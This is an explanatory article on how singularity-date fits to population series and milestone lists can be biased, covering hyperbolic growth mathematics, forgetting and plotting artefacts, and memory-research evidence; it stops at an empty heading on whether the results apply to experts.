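# Bias in fitting singularity models to historical data

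## What singularity models are and how they are fitted to history

A singularity model is a mathematical description of growth that keeps speeding up. In its strict form, the growing quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, called the singularity date (t*). Physicists, economists and historians have fitted such models to world population, world economic output, and lists of turning points that run from the first stars to the internet. Most of the fitted dates fall in this century. The best known comes from a half-joking 1960 forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

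"Technological singularity" is a looser term. Anders Sandberg's 2010 conference paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* sorts its uses into nine meanings, including accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Another is literally infinite progress, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. He also names three ways that fits to history can go wrong, all of them through the choice of data or equation.

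### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays fixed. Hyperbolic growth follows the formula x = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant, and its doubling time shrinks as t approaches t*. In the table, all three start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50, and t* is year 100 for the hyperbolic curve.

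| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.98 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

The columns have the same figures at years 0 and 50, so they can't be told apart from those figures alone. After year 50, the hyperbolic column grows faster. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on, with each taking half the remaining time. These intervals add up to 100 years, so the column doubles infinitely many times before year 100.

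### Where the infinity comes from

Exponential growth obeys x' = a·x, where x' is the yearly change in x and a is the constant percentage growth rate. Hyperbolic growth obeys x' = a·x², so its percentage growth rate is a·x, which rises as x rises.

The easiest way to solve the second equation is to look at 1/x instead of x. The yearly change in 1/x is −x'/x², which equals −a. So 1/x falls along a straight line:

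1/x = 1/x₀ − a·t

where x₀ is the starting value. A falling straight line has to hit zero, and this one does so at t* = 1/(a·x₀). When 1/x is zero, x is infinite. Turned the right way up, the solution is x = C/(t* − t) with C = 1/a. The table uses a = 0.01 and x₀ = 1, hence the singularity in year 100.

The general rule is x' = a·x^φ, and everything depends on the exponent φ. At φ = 1 growth is exponential and x stays finite at every date. Below 1 the percentage growth rate falls as x grows, and again nothing becomes infinite. Above 1 there is always a singularity, at

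t* = x₀^(1−φ) / (a·(φ − 1)).

With the same a and x₀ as before, the infinity comes in year 100 if φ = 2, year 200 if φ = 1.5, and year 1,000 if φ = 1.1. Even a φ barely above 1 leads to infinity, only later. Johansen and Sornette (2001) make this point about their own version of the equation in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

The usual explanation for why φ would be above 1 for a human quantity such as population comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. In this model, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Technology in turn determines how many people can live at subsistence level. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to the population, which gives x' = a·x².

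Growth can also speed up forever without any t*. Sandberg reports equations by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a small change produces a singularity. If X' = (1 + log X)·X, then X grows as exp(eᵗ − 1), which is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes exp(tan t), which is infinite when t reaches about 1.57. It is hard to see how anyone could tell these two equations apart using a few dozen rough historical estimates.

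### What t* means to the people who use it

Almost nobody who fits these curves expects an infinite number of people or an infinite amount of money. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" and treat t* as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, like the point at which water freezes. They also use the example of a coin spinning on a table, which in the idealised mathematics makes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but in practice is stopped by friction just before. Sandberg agrees and adds the example of gravity. Newton's and Einstein's equations both contain singularities, which physicists interpret as limits of the theory. He argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on how badly it behaves later.

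The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, so a plausible account of how knowledge grows must exclude it. Sandberg replied that an abstract model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Other factors can take over near t*, and the model can still be accurate up to that point.

Interpreting the singularity as a change of regime seems reasonable, but it can make the model hard to test. World population growth peaked around 1970 and has slowed since. Johansen and Sornette, who put t* at 2052, give or take ten years, answer that the peak came only about 80 years before t*, or 4% of the period they study, and that the slowdown is what the start of the transition should look like. If both acceleration and deceleration support the model, it is difficult to name a population figure that would count against it.

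Users of these models also disagree about what the new regime will be. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, treats t* as an inflection point after which the pace of change will gradually slow. In an interview with HSE University, his employer in Moscow, he dated one such singularity to 2018. David Roodman, an economist who fitted a model of this kind for the funder Open Philanthropy, interprets the infinity as a symptom of instability. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) allows for an economic explosion, a collapse, or some mixture of the two. He also notes that real innovations take time to spread. A model that moves in finite steps never reaches infinity, though it can still reach very large numbers.

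Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted a continuous curve to a list of historical turning points and got a singularity date, t*, of about 2058. When they ran the same model forward one event at a time, the next turning point fell at about 2045 and the one after at about 2065, past the supposed singularity, with nothing special happening in between. They call the 2065 date purely speculative. They conclude that t* has practically nothing to do with limits or slowdowns, because the equations contain no limiting factor. This is a serious objection to treating t* as the date of a transition, but not to the weaker claim that growth has been faster than exponential.

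### Two kinds of data, two routes to a date

Some analysts work from measured series, which are estimates of one quantity, such as world population or world output, at many dates. One way to estimate t* from such a series, which follows from the derivation above, is to plot 1/x against time, fit a straight line, and find where it reaches zero. Bellina and colleagues did this with world population from the year 1000 to 2020, fixing the line to pass through the 2020 value and fitting only its slope, and found that it reaches zero in about 2084. For world output from 700 to 2018, they used φ = 1.5 instead of 2 and got about 2048.

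Another way is to guess t* first. The analyst picks a candidate date, works out how many years before it each data point lies, and plots the quantity against that number on a log-log plot, a chart with both axes logarithmic. Any power law is a straight line on such a chart, and hyperbolic growth is a power law in the time remaining. Johansen and Sornette began this way because an automatic search for the best t* failed. With few points and large fluctuations, many different solutions fitted almost equally well. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and the later dates fitted the recent figures better and the early figures worse. When they let t* vary freely, the plain curve gave 2078, and a more elaborate curve, with oscillations that speed up towards the end, gave 2056. Their range of 2052 ± 10 comes from refitting the second curve to eight versions of the data with a few points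 added or removed. One version, ending in 1970, disagreed markedly with the rest.

Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the most careful of the three methods. It models history as a growth process subject to random shocks and estimates the exponent φ from the data together with the other parameters. For world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates a φ of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median explosion year of 2047. His simulations account for random shocks and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

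The other kind of data is the milestone list, a dated list of events that somebody has judged to be turning points. It contains no measured quantity, only dates, so the analyst has to build a quantity out of them. Korotayev did it with the 27 milestones, compiled by Theodore Modis, that lie behind one of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's charts. The steps are these:

1. Measure the gap from each milestone to the next. The list has agriculture 11,000 years ago and the wheel and writing 4,907 years ago, a gap of 6,093 years.
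2. Turn each gap into a rate by dividing one by it. A gap of 6,093 years is a rate of about 0.00016 milestones a year.
3. Plot the rates against the time remaining before a candidate t*, and keep the date for which a power law fits best.

The best-fitting date was 2029, and the fitted curve was rate = 2.054/(2029 − t), so each gap is roughly half the time left before 2029. For agriculture, the formula gives a gap of about 5,400 years, while the list has 6,093. The curve has an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for an exponential curve. The exponential is a weak comparison, though, because it would have to fit ten billion years with a single doubling time.

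Bellina and colleagues analyzed the same list differently, fitting a straight line to the gaps themselves, and got 2058, with an error of about 18 years either way. They think the disagreement with earlier work probably comes from fitting technique, but dating may also play a part. They count the ages on the list back from 2020, which puts the transistor and the structure of DNA at around 1970, some twenty years too late. Shifting every date by twenty years shifts t* by the same amount. On a second list, by the physicist Alexander Panov, Korotayev found 2027, while Bellina and colleagues found 2016, which had already passed when they published.

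Population series and milestone lists follow different curves. In a population series, the number of people grows hyperbolically toward infinity. In a milestone list, the rate of milestones grows this way, while their running count grows only logarithmically, rising slowly until very near the end. Bellina and colleagues criticize some earlier writers for treating the two patterns as products of one process. So when Korotayev finds that a milestone list and a population series both point to the late 2020s, the agreement is weaker support for that date than it looks.

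### Sandberg's three warnings

Sandberg's warnings take up only a few sentences of his paper, which Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). They concern models fitted to lists of milestones ("paradigm shifts" and other separate events). The first is that these fits rely on little data. One formula in his survey, for a series of "mindsteps" that converges on 2053, uses five data points.

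Memory effects also put too many recent entries on a list. People have more information about recent times, and recent events may look more dramatic to them than distant ones. The gaps between recent entries then come out short and the gaps between old entries long, as they would in a real acceleration.

Analysts can also cherry-pick, consciously or not, by choosing data points that fit the curve they expect. Sandberg cites a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, for this, but its abstract fits the point about memory better. Schmidhuber observes that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within the next few decades, then asks whether this impression is a by-product of how humans allot memory to the past.

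The last warning is that people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try equations that contain one. This matters because fitting C/(t* − t) to a steadily rising series will produce a singularity date even if the true growth was exponential, whereas fitting an exponential never will. Roodman leaves φ open, which at least lets the data influence whether the fitted model contains a singularity. Belief can also bias the choice of equation against singularities. Earlier in the paper, Sandberg remarks that economists who publish growth models usually seem to avoid explosive growth by choosing equations that rule it out.

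He does not measure any of the three effects or claim that they make any particular fit wrong. He also concludes that long-run growth and the economic models lend support to some forms of the singularity concept. The warnings are best read as hypotheses about how a fit could mislead, and each needs its own evidence.

Sandberg writes that population models "may be less biased", presumably because they are fitted to a measured series, so nobody has to choose which events count as turning points. But these models do not necessarily track technology, which is what most readers want to know about, and human biology limits how fast a population can grow.

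Sandberg also doubts that historical data of either kind can show whether an intelligence explosion will happen. As the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, an intelligence explosion begins when machines become able to design better machines. Fits to history assume a large process that is already under way, and Sandberg thinks they can probably neither support nor refute a process of Good's kind. He describes a model by Ray Solomonoff that illustrates the problem. In that model, a squared term much like the one in x' = a·x² produces a singularity between about 5 and 22 years after the start, depending on how much money goes into AI. But the model starts only when machines reach nearly human ability, and that date can't be found in any series of past populations or milestones.

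## How forgetting and plotting can produce acceleration from a steady rate

Memory effects can make the gaps on a milestone list shrink towards the present even if turning points have always come at the same rate. One simple kind of forgetting produces exactly the pattern of a singularity model, including a date at which the gaps shrink to zero.

### The arithmetic of forgetting

Let τ be the age of an event, meaning the number of years between the event and the compiling of the list. The retention function R(τ) is the probability that an event of that age still appears on the list. It covers every reason for an absence: nobody wrote the event down, the record perished, or the compiler thought it too minor to include. If events happen at a true rate of λ a year, a reader of the list sees

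observed rate = true rate × retention = λ·R(τ).

If λ stays constant and people forget nothing until it reaches age τ0, retention is 1 up to that age. If retention then falls in inverse proportion to age, R(τ) = τ0/τ and the observed rate is λτ0/τ.

Adding up this rate between ages a and b gives the number of entries in that interval, λτ0·ln(b/a). This number depends only on the ratio of the two ages, so each doubling of age holds the same number of entries, λτ0·ln 2, whether it runs from 100 to 200 years ago or from 10,000 to 20,000. The average gap between entries is one divided by the observed rate, or τ/(λτ0), so it grows in proportion to age.

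The last step is to replace ages with calendar dates. If the compiler finishes in year T, an event in year t has age T − t, and the observed rate is

λτ0/(T − t).

This is the hyperbolic formula C/(t* − t), with C = λτ0 and t* = T. The events on the list appear to accelerate toward the date it was compiled, although their actual rate is constant.

For example, suppose one turning point happens every year (λ = 1) and people remember everything for four years (τ0 = 4). About 4% of the events from 100 years ago are still on the list, so the gaps there are about 25 years. Only 0.4% of those from 1,000 years ago are, so the gaps are about 250 years. The list has about 2.8 entries for each doubling of age. It includes about 35 of the 10,000 turning points from the last 10,000 years, four of them from the last four years.

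Those gaps are averages. If events happen at random, the gap between a 100-year-old entry and the next newer one averages 20 years, while the gap to the next older one averages 33 years. Both averages are still proportional to the entry's age.

In this example, the observed rate levels off at one event a year once ages drop below four, because nobody can remember more events than happened. The rate becomes infinite only on the curve that an analyst extends from the older entries.

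Korotayev's fitted curve for the Modis list, 2.054/(2029 − t), has the same form. A steady rate with λτ0 of about 2 would produce the same curve, except for the 2029 date.

### Other kinds of forgetting

The result depends heavily on the retention function. All four rows of the table use a rate of one event per year and differ only in the forgetting.

| Retention at age τ | Gap at age 100 (years) | Gap at age 1,000 (years) | Entries aged 100–200 | Entries aged 1,000–2,000 |
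|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| √(4/τ) | 5 | 16 | 17 | 52 |
| 4/τ | 25 | 250 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Halves every 100 years | 2 | 1,024 | 36 | 0.14 |

Exponential forgetting, in the bottom row, makes the observed rate double every century as the present approaches. This acceleration is exponential, so it has no singularity date. Such forgetting also leaves almost nothing on the list from before about 1,000 years ago, so it can't explain a list that reaches back to agriculture, let alone to the formation of galaxies.

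The slower power law, √(4/τ), becomes infinite at the date of compilation and makes a straight line on a log-log plot. But its gaps grow only with the square root of age, and each doubling of age holds more entries than the more recent one. Published milestone lists don't follow this pattern. The gaps in the Modis list are roughly half the time remaining, all the way back.

Forgetting alone can turn a steady rate of events into a list like that one only if the share of events remembered falls roughly as 1/τ. Psychologists can measure whether people forget historical events this way. If people forget more slowly, forgetting can still account for part of the acceleration on a list, with the rest coming from history or from the compiler's choices.

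### Schmidhuber's conjecture

In a 2006 paper, Schmidhuber both presented the pattern and questioned it. He chose 2040 as the date on which history converges, called it Ω, and counted back in human lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 2⁹ lifetimes before Ω, or about 41,000 years. The bow and arrow came at 2⁸ lifetimes, agriculture at 2⁷ and writing at 2⁶. The industrial revolution based on personal computers and the World Wide Web came half a lifetime before Ω, in 2000. He allowed for an error of not much more than 10% in each date.

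The entries are broad. The one at 2³ lifetimes, or the year 1400, includes the largest empire in history, Chinese and European voyages of exploration, guns, the Renaissance, printing in Europe and the Reformation. With so much to choose from, it is very likely that something important happened near the required date.

He conjectures that individuals and societies give the same amount of memory to each of a series of ever longer intervals, so events between two and four lifetimes ago get about as much memory as events between four and eight lifetimes ago. Equal memory for each doubling of age means that memory per year falls in inverse proportion to age, which is the 1/τ rule. He suggests that this pattern may be why there has "never been a shortage of prophets predicting that the end is near".

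Schmidhuber illustrates the idea with an imaginary historian in 1525, who might have noticed that printing came to Europe around 1444, that Europeans reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 96 years and history converges in 1540. The example illustrates the idea well, but it isn't evidence that people in 1525 saw the past this way, because Schmidhuber made up the historian and picked the three events himself.

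He also mentions a "similar plausible type of memory decay", in which all events older than n years get an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. If that amount is the total for all those events, the two rules differ a lot. Each doubling of age would get half as much memory as the next more recent doubling, and old entries would soon disappear from the list. If the amount is the share for each event of age n, the two rules are the same.

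An apparent problem for the conjecture is that pure 1/τ forgetting would make the list converge on 2006, when Schmidhuber wrote the paper, but he has it converging 34 years later. He offers a possible explanation in another paper from the same year, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, where he remarks that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. A careful compiler will therefore hesitate to include recent events, so retention should level off over the last few decades instead of following 1/τ up to the present.

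A retention function that levels off in this way is R(τ) = τ0/(τ0 + τ). It hardly differs from τ0/τ for old events, but the observed rate becomes λτ0/(T + τ0 − t), which is infinite τ0 years after the list was finished. Setting τ0 at 34 years puts the singularity in 2040. If turning points happen steadily, one every 24 years, there have been about 1,700 since modern humans left Africa. The list would contain about ten, one for each halving of the time left before 2040, which is very nearly the list that Schmidhuber published. This example is only a demonstration, but it shows that forgetting can produce a singularity date some decades in the future. Forgetting predicts a fixed interval, not necessarily zero, between the date of compilation and t*.

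### Why the points fall near a diagonal

Besides forgetting, the usual way of charting milestones also helps make a steady process look like it has shrinking gaps. Kurzweil's chart plots the gap between each event and the next against the event's age, with both axes logarithmic. A gap can't be longer than the age of the event that begins it, because the next event must also have happened before somebody compiled the list. Agriculture began 11,000 years ago, so the gap after it can't be longer than 11,000 years. Every point therefore lies on or below the diagonal where gap equals age, whatever happened in history.

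This boundary does not create a trend by itself. With one event every year and no forgetting, the points lie along a horizontal line at a gap of one year, far below the diagonal for old events. A trend appears when a compiler covers a very long span with few entries. If 27 entries run from ten billion years ago to ten years ago, the ages fall by a factor of a billion in 26 steps, so each age is on average about 2.2 times the next. The typical gap is then a little more than half of the event's age, which is about what Korotayev found. Any 27 entries that cover all of cosmic and human history and are spread fairly evenly over the powers of ten will give something close to this line.

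The fit will also look excellent, but a high R² on this kind of chart is weak evidence of anything. If a computer placed the 27 entries at random, evenly over the powers of ten, the straight line on the log-log plot would still have an R² of about 0.97, because a twofold or threefold scatter in either direction is tiny compared with a billionfold range. Korotayev's 0.999 isn't directly comparable, since he searched for the t* that gave the best fit.

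### Is the singularity always "now"?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that "ANY log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at Time 0", meaning the present. The critic Kevin Drum had taken Kurzweil's chart, which stopped about 30 years before the present, and extended its line to the right. The line pointed to a singularity now. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have found the same in 1800 if he had drawn the chart then. (Franklin died in 1790, but any chart-maker of 1800 will do.)

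Kelly is right that the present has a special place on these charts because the chart-maker measures time back from it. A logarithmic axis has no zero. If it shows years before the present, equal steps to the right lead from 1,000 years ago to 100, then to 10, and so on, without ever reaching the present. A straight line on which gaps are proportional to age must then lead to a gap of zero at the present, so measuring time this way assumes t* = now.

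"Any" is wrong, though, because a steady rate with a complete record gives a horizontal line, with the same gap between events at time zero as everywhere else. Kelly also treats exponential growth as a straight line on a log-log plot, but it is straight on a chart with only one logarithmic axis. If the rate of events grew exponentially and the record were complete, the points on Kurzweil's kind of chart would bend, and the gap would level off at a small positive number as the present approached.

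The Franklin example depends on what produces the line. If Korotayev's curve is literally true and people forget nothing, then in 1800 there were 229 years to go before 2029, and the typical gap was about 110 years. A chart-maker in 1800 would find that the last completed gap began around 1580, and that the points bent away from the straight line well before that. A careful fit would give 2029, not 1800. If instead steady events and 1/τ forgetting produce the line, the chart-maker gets 1800, as Kelly says. Kelly's claim about Franklin is therefore a prediction of the memory hypothesis and does not follow from the geometry of charts. Kelly, like Schmidhuber with his historian of 1525, had no real list from the period to check the claim against.

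Kelly's point about charts with ordinary axes is stronger. An exponential curve looks nearly vertical at its right-hand edge wherever the chart ends. The Technium reproduces a series of such charts by Philip Winston, each ending ten years after the previous one. The part that looks vertical in one chart looks flat in the next. No date on an exponential curve is special, and the apparent takeoff comes from the scale of the axes. But a hyperbolic curve does have a special date, and its doubling times shrink however the chart is drawn. Kelly's argument therefore refutes a singularity read off an exponential curve, but not one based on a properly fitted hyperbola.

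It also doesn't address the idea of a singularity as a change of regime. A reader commenting on a later version of the essay, on Kelly's Substack, objected that the rules can change abruptly even while the measured quantity moves smoothly. In a reply, someone who appears to be Kelly agreed and admitted to mixing up the two ideas.

### The same artefact in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists have long faced a similar puzzle, in which rates of evolution seem to rise towards the present, or when measured over shorter periods, in data from genomes to fossils. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that most of the pattern is an artefact of dividing by time and then plotting the result against time.

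A rate of evolution is an amount of change divided by the interval over which it occurred. The measured change includes some error, and the error in measuring a bone doesn't depend on whether the two fossils are a thousand or a million years apart. Suppose that error alone makes two animals seem to differ by 1% in length. The apparent rate is 1% per thousand years if they lived 1,000 years apart, but 0.001% per thousand years if they lived a million years apart. A plot of this apparent rate against the interval is a hyperbola, which becomes a straight line with a slope of −1 on log-log axes.

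O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted five published datasets with the equation

rate = h/t + m·t + b,

where t is the interval, h/t is the hyperbolic part, m·t is a steady trend and b is a constant rate. The hyperbolic part dominated at short intervals in all five. They then shuffled the data. They took all the amounts of change in a dataset, reassigned them at random to the intervals, and calculated new rates, which destroyed any real relation between change and time. The largest dataset has 5,886 observations of body size. The equation explained 86.9% of the variation when they fitted it to the real data, and an average of 85.6% when they fitted it to shuffled data and applied it to the real rates. The difference is statistically significant, but tiny.

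A control used 25,000 simulated evolutionary trees in which new species appeared at a constant rate, with no measurement error. The rates stayed flat and formed a hyperbola only after shuffling, so the method doesn't always find a hyperbola. In data on genetic substitutions, the fits to shuffled data were clearly worse than the fit to the real data, which suggests that those data contain some real signal. But in other constant-rate simulations with a lot of noise, the method sometimes found a trend that wasn't there.

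The statistician Karl Pearson described the underlying problem more than a century ago with a story that O'Meara and Beaulieu retell. A biologist divides the lengths of the thigh bone and the shin bone by the length of the upper arm bone and finds that the two ratios correlate closely across skeletons, not knowing that an imp has mixed up the bones. The ratios still correlate because they share a denominator.

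Milestone lists are an extreme case of the same structure, because the rate is always one divided by the gap. Plotting this rate against the gap would give a slope of −1 for any list, including a list of random dates. Korotayev and others instead plot it against the time remaining before t*, so their result isn't true by definition. But in a sparse list that covers many powers of ten, the gap is roughly a fixed share of the time remaining, so the two plots look similar.

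O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend comparing rates over equal lengths of time. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate at the present. For milestones, this would mean counting entries per century instead of inverting the gaps between them. Counting would avoid the shared denominator, but with 27 entries over ten billion years, almost every century would be empty. It also would not correct for forgetting, because old centuries would still be missing most of their events.

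Palaeontologists also have to deal with missing events, since the fossil record preserves some periods better than others. In *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, Reijenga and Close (2025) examined how fast groups of organisms gained and lost species. The apparent link between rate and duration disappeared from the fossil record when they controlled for sampling bias. They leave open whether the link is an artefact in general or whether fossils differ from molecular data. Their approach is closer to what milestone lists need than the shuffling test is, but it requires information about how complete the record is, which a milestone list doesn't contain.

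### Telling forgetting from acceleration

These effects don't rule out a real acceleration in history. The observed rate is the product of two unknowns, the true rate and retention. A steady rate with 1/τ forgetting, a 1/τ acceleration with perfect memory, and a 1/√τ acceleration with 1/√τ forgetting all produce the same list, so no curve-fitting method can distinguish them from the dates alone.

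Because retention can't exceed 1, the true rate was at least as high as the observed rate at every date. A list therefore gives a lower bound on the pace of past change but no upper bound.

Other knowledge can make some combinations unlikely. A strictly steady rate means that a typical century 30,000 years ago had as many turning points as the twentieth century, even though thousands of times fewer people were alive to bring them about. Extended over ten billion years, the worked example would need ten billion turning points, which few people would believe. So forgetting seems more likely to exaggerate an acceleration than to explain all of it, at least over the longest spans.

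The best way to separate forgetting from real acceleration is to compare lists compiled at different dates. Forgetting depends on an event's age, so if it alone produced the acceleration, lists from 1900 and 2000 should give singularity dates 100 years apart. If people forgot nothing and the acceleration were truly hyperbolic, both lists would give the same t*. A mixture would give a shift between these two extremes. When forgetting and real acceleration each supply half of the steepening, as in the 1/√τ case, the fitted date moves by about six months for every year between lists.

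A later t* with each addition of new data doesn't prove forgetting, however, because a hyperbola fitted to exponential growth gives the same result even with a perfect record. Comparing how lists compiled at different dates cover the same period can distinguish forgetting from exponential growth. In the worked example, a compiler in 1900 would include about 2.8 events from the eighteenth century, and a compiler in 2000 would include only 1.6, because the century is further in the past. With exponential growth and no forgetting, both lists would have the same eighteenth-century entries.

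Both checks need lists from well-separated dates. Schmidhuber complained that the historians behind Kurzweil's chart were all contemporaries and so presumably shared a bias. Averaging their lists may remove individual quirks, but it can't remove a memory effect they all share. Schmidhuber's own papers are too close together to help. In *The New AI* (2003), he used breakthroughs in computing to put the convergence at around 2040, and his 2006 list of all human history gives the same date. In a 2012 update of the 2006 paper, he still has history converging "within the next few decades" and still asks whether memory is responsible. Forgetting would have moved t* by only three years between 2003 and 2006, far less than the uncertainty in any of these fits, and Schmidhuber was not really drawing up a new list, because he reused his own milestones.

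## What memory studies show about which events get remembered

Several researchers have measured how attention to past events falls as the events get older. Over roughly the last 800 years, the best of these measurements come close to the 1/τ rule, under which forgetting can make a steady run of events look like a hyperbola. But they mostly measure attention, such as how often newspapers mention a year, while milestone lists depend on somebody's judgement of importance. Many lists also reach much further back than 800 years.

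### Records, recall and importance

The retention function combines several effects. An old event may be missing from a list because no trace of it survives (loss of records), or because the compiler doesn't think of it even though a trace survives in a library or museum (loss of recall). A recent event is included because its recency makes it seem more important than it is (inflated importance), although the same compiler would leave out an equally important event from 1400.

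If a list's only flaw is that it omits old events, it still gives a lower bound on the pace of change. But if people also overrate recent events, the list can overstate the recent rate, because it may include recent events that would not meet the standard applied to older ones.

### What people name when asked about world history

Liu and colleagues (2009) asked university students in 12 countries, including China, India, Russia, Brazil and Portugal, to name the most important events and people in world history. World War II came first among the events and Hitler among the people. The past 100 years accounted for 72% of the events nominated and 78% of the people. A 2005 study with six Asian and six Western samples had found that more than two thirds of nominations came from the past 100 years, which Liu and colleagues call a "huge recency effect".

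If turning points had come at a steady rate since the invention of writing about 5,000 years ago, and people remembered all of them, about 2% would fall in the past century. If people instead remembered everything from the last four years and forgot older events according to the 1/τ rule, about half of the turning points they remembered would fall in the past century. The students' figure was 72%, so 1/τ forgetting isn't enough to explain it if turning points came at a steady rate.

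However, the percentages count nominations, so if 500 students name World War II, it counts 500 times, while a milestone list would include it once. The twentieth century may also have actually been more eventful, with two world wars and a far larger population. The surveys show a strong preference for recent events, but we can't infer the shape of a retention function from them.

The events people treat as important also depend on how the question is asked. Open questions mostly bring up politics and war. Techio, Bobowik and colleagues (2010) instead had people rate listed events on a scale. World War II still scored as important, but respondents did not rate wars and political events above the Industrial Revolution. Some of the tilt toward recent events in open surveys therefore probably comes from people failing to recall older ones, since they seem willing to grant that an older, slower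 change mattered when reminded of it.

### Mentions of past years in newspapers

The closest thing to a measured retention function is in *On forgetting the historical past* (Pollmann, 1998), which counted how often three newspapers, mostly in issues from 1994, mentioned each year back to 1200.

| Newspaper | Words | Mentions of past years | Most recent year with no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung | 26.2 million | 73,423 | 1557 |
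| NRC Handelsblad | 27 million | 63,471 | 1717 |
| International Herald Tribune | 18 million | 22,656 | 1807 |

The papers differ a lot in how much they write about the past, but mentions fall off in the same way in all three. Pollmann tried 11 equations, and the best was

mentions = c₀ + c₁/τ,

where τ is the number of years before the newspaper appeared and c₀ and c₁ are constants. With mentions averaged over ten-year periods, the R² was between 0.955 and 0.963. The same equation also did best for 1930 to 1993, a period for which Pollmann added Le Monde, The Times and El Mundo. Some years stand out from the curve, notably 1944 and 1945, and round years get extra mentions.

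This supports the 1/τ rule well over several centuries, but the fit is less exact than one would expect from the R². Most mentions are of recent years, so those years dominate the R², and a curve could fit the Middle Ages badly and still have a high R². The constant c₀ also departs from pure 1/τ, and it matters most for the oldest years, where mentions are rarest.

Distance from the present seems to be enough to produce the curve in mentions of past years, even if recent years did not contain more events. For a different purpose, Pollmann also counted mentions of future years, from 1996 to 2030, and they fall off with distance from the present in the same way, with an R² between 0.843 and 0.880. A real acceleration of history cannot explain why 2020 gets fewer mentions than 2000. Forgetting and lost records cannot explain it either, because in 1994 neither year had happened yet.

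Pollmann distinguishes between losing a memory, or finding it harder to retrieve, and no longer paying attention to it. He thinks his curves show a loss of attention. A journalist can look up the date of a battle, but first needs a reason to mention the battle, and such reasons become rarer as time passes. He calls this "cognitive distance" and offers it only as a suggestion.

Pollmann and Baayen (2001), in *Computing historical consciousness*, extended the count to ten collections of newspaper text in six languages and again found that attention falls in inverse proportion to distance in time. They also found a break at about 50 years, beyond which attention fades at a distinctly different rate, so a single 1/τ curve is a simplification. They report that the pattern is largely independent of when the newspapers appeared, as expected if attention depends on an event's age. But the years they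 counted end in 1990 or 1993, so this is a weak test because the newspapers probably come from much the same period.

### Papers, patents and songs

Nautilus magazine reported that César Hidalgo and colleagues found a different curve when they traced how attention fades for songs, films, sports stars, patents and scientific papers, including physics articles from 1896 to 2016. They concluded that conversation sustains attention for about five to 30 years. Attention then declines more slowly, sustained by written and online records. Music fades from conversation fastest, in a little under six years, while biographies take 20 to 30.

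The team's model represents attention as the sum of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow. It fitted better than a single exponential or a log-normal curve, which earlier researchers had proposed, but this doesn't show that it would fit better than 1/τ. The model covers decades. Over thousands of years it would predict almost no remaining attention, as any exponential decay would.

The two results are easier to reconcile if events fade at different speeds. Suppose each event fades exponentially at its own rate q, so that its chance of still being on a list at age τ is e^(−qτ). Suppose also that these rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum Q. The average over all events is

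R(τ) = (1 − e^(−Qτ)) / (Qτ).

For old events the exponential term is negligible, which leaves 1/(Qτ), or 4/τ if the maximum rate Q is 25% a year. Each event fades exponentially, but the whole collection follows the 1/τ rule because the fast-fading events drop out first and leave the slow ones. Nobody has shown that historical events have such an even spread of rates. The example shows only that exponential decay for comparable songs or papers is compatible with 1/τ decay for the past as a whole.

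### Importance and the age of the person judging

People also inflate the importance of events from their youth and early adulthood. Rubin, Rahhal and Poon (1998), in *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best*, reviewed evidence that older adults judge the most important world events to have come from the years when they were between 10 and 30. Two groups of 30 older adults also answered multiple-choice questions about the Academy Awards, the World Series and current events more accurately for that period. Since older adults both know more about these years and rate their events as more important, it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from recall and how much from judgments of importance.

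Two studies by Koppel and Berntsen, which The New Republic described, come closer to isolating importance. Koppel and Berntsen asked how old a person was likely to be when the most important public event of their lifetime took place. In the first study, about 80% of respondents chose an age between 11 and 30, although those years are a quarter of an 80-year life. The second study used a more objectively worded question and found a similar pattern. Respondents were estimating for a life in general and were not asked to recall particular events. They seem to expect important events to happen when a person is young.

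This bias has a different shape from 1/τ. It produces a bump in the years when a generation was between 10 and 30, and the bump moves further from the present as that generation ages. Someone who compiled a list in 2000 at age 65 was between 10 and 30 from 1945 to 1965, a period that includes the invention of the transistor and the discovery of the structure of DNA. Both may well deserve their places on the list, but if most compilers of milestone lists are of a similar age, they share this bump.

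### Do the results apply to experts?

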